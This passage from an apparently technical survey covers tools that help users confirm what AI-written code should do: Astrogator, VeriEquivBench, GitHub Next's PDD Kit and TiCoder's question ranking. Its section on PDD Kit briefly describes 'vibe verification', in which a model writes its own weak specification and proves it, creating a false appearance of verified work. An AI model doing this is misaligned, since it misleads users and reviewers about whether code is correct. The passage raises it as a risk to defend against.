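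Councilman and colleagues had each of six language models write ten programs for each of 21 tasks. Astrogator accepted 83% of the 334 correct programs and rejected 92% of the 926 incorrect ones. Of the programs it accepted, 80% were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs.

These figures don't measure whether users can confirm a specification, because the researchers wrote the specifications themselves and tested no users. One file-copying task accounts for 49 of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted. Those programs copied the file from the controller instead of the remote computer. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if both computers held the same file. It listed this assumption in its output, and Councilman and colleagues expect a user to reject it. Of the 70 incorrect programs, 61 depended on assumptions of this kind, so the user has to check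 the assumptions as well as the specification.

Seven others did more than the specification required. For example, some always restarted the computer when they should have done so only if necessary. Astrogator has no strict frame condition, which means it tolerates extra actions. It allows them because many are harmless, such as installing a program that the task needs.

In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent write both the code and a Dafny specification, then try to prove them equivalent before involving the user. Equivalence means that the code satisfies the specification and the specification allows only what the code does. A model then translates the specification into ordinary language for the user to confirm.

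For example, suppose the task is to return the larger of a and b, but the specification requires only that the result be at least a. The code satisfies this specification, but so would returning a million for 2 and 3. The equivalence proof therefore fails, and the user never has to judge the specification. But the proof can't show which reading is right, so the survey user still has to notice the problem in the description.

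Equivalence is also too strict a test when several outputs are acceptable. For example, a search for 2 in the list [2,2] may return either position. The best model Zeng and colleagues tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, produced no equivalent pair on their benchmark, though newer models may do better. They used a model judge in place of users, so this study doesn't show whether people would catch errors in the descriptions either.

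GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research and published in November, is meant for teams. It reads the existing code, asks the team questions about what the software should do, and records the answers in a plain-language document that two reviewers must approve. A model turns the parts it can formalise into Verus specifications, and Verus checks a proof that the agent's code satisfies them. Tests cover the rest. If the requirements contradict each other, the tool asks the team to resolve the contradiction.

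GitHub Next warns against "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and proves something too weak to matter. Having people approve the intended behaviour first is a sensible defence, but the sentence they approve can also be too weak. For example, a program that never gives anyone a token satisfies GitHub Next's sentence "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", although the team presumably wants administrators to get theirs. The model could also omit a condition when translating the document into a formal specification. The results for incomplete explanations suggest that a clear summary could then make reviewers more confident without helping them find the omission.

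GitHub Next's chart illustrates how the tool would shift people's time from review to planning, but it isn't based on measurements. It is still unknown whether reviewers using PDD Kit catch more mistakes.

### What to ask first

Users will answer only so many questions, so the order matters. If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, TiCoder gives the test the score

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

and asks about the test with the highest score. An even split scores 1 and removes half the candidates whether the user answers yes or no.

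Take the ten sampled programs for "remove duplicates" described earlier. Six kept one copy of each number in the original order, three kept one copy and sorted the list, and one dropped repeated numbers. Assume that the last one also kept the original order. Two possible questions are:

| Question | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should [3,1] give [3,1]? | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Should [1,2,3,2,4] give [1,3,4]? | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |

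TiCoder would ask about sorting first. But suppose it takes a minute to fix the order and ten hours to redo a survey analysis that handled repeated numbers wrongly. If the shares of the samples reflect what users want, leaving out the question about sorting wastes 0.3 × 1 minute, or 18 seconds, on average. Leaving out the question about repeated numbers wastes 0.1 × 600 minutes, or an hour. The question about repeated numbers is therefore worth asking first, even though that misunderstanding is rarer.

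Sometimes one example covers both points. A user who approves [3,1] for the list [3,1,3] wants one copy of each number and accepts the original order. Asking about this example scores 0.67, higher than either of the other questions.

The score also fails when every candidate makes the same mistake. If all ten keep one copy, the test that expects [1,3,4] scores zero, even though it is the question the survey user most needs to see. A tool could reserve one question for a plausible output that none of its programs returns.

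A high-scoring test can also fail to eliminate any candidates. For an MBPP task about the zeros in a list, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder leaves crashes out of the score, so the test got 8/11, or 0.73. But the reference solution crashed too, which counts as "undefined", so the answer eliminated no candidates.

Lahiri considers it an open problem to rank questions by the number of bugs they would prevent, especially for large programs, where sampling many candidates takes a lot of computation. Some questions also make more sense once the code exists. A user who asks for a copy of a project from GitHub may not know that this requires a program called git. Once a candidate relies on git, the tool can ask whether git is installed.

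### When the user has no settled answer

A user who has never thought about ties or empty lists may not be able to answer yes or no. TiCoder also offers "undefined", but that means the input is out of scope. A user who wants the program to handle an empty list, but hasn't decided how, needs a separate option such as "not sure".

Without that option, the user may approve whatever the tool proposes. The participants who all approved 0 but often typed 3 show how much the form of a question can affect the answer, even when only one answer is right. An undecided user is probably even easier to sway. Showing the possible outputs side by side, as in "[1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4]?", at least avoids favouring one of them.

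A user who is asked to confirm a test may decide on the answer on the spot, having had no preference before. That is often fine, since somebody has to decide how the code handles an empty list. But an approved test looks the same whether the user cared about the answer or picked one to get past the question. If a later change breaks the test, a programmer could spend hours preserving behaviour that nobody wanted. Recording "not sure" next to the test would let the programmer know to ask again.
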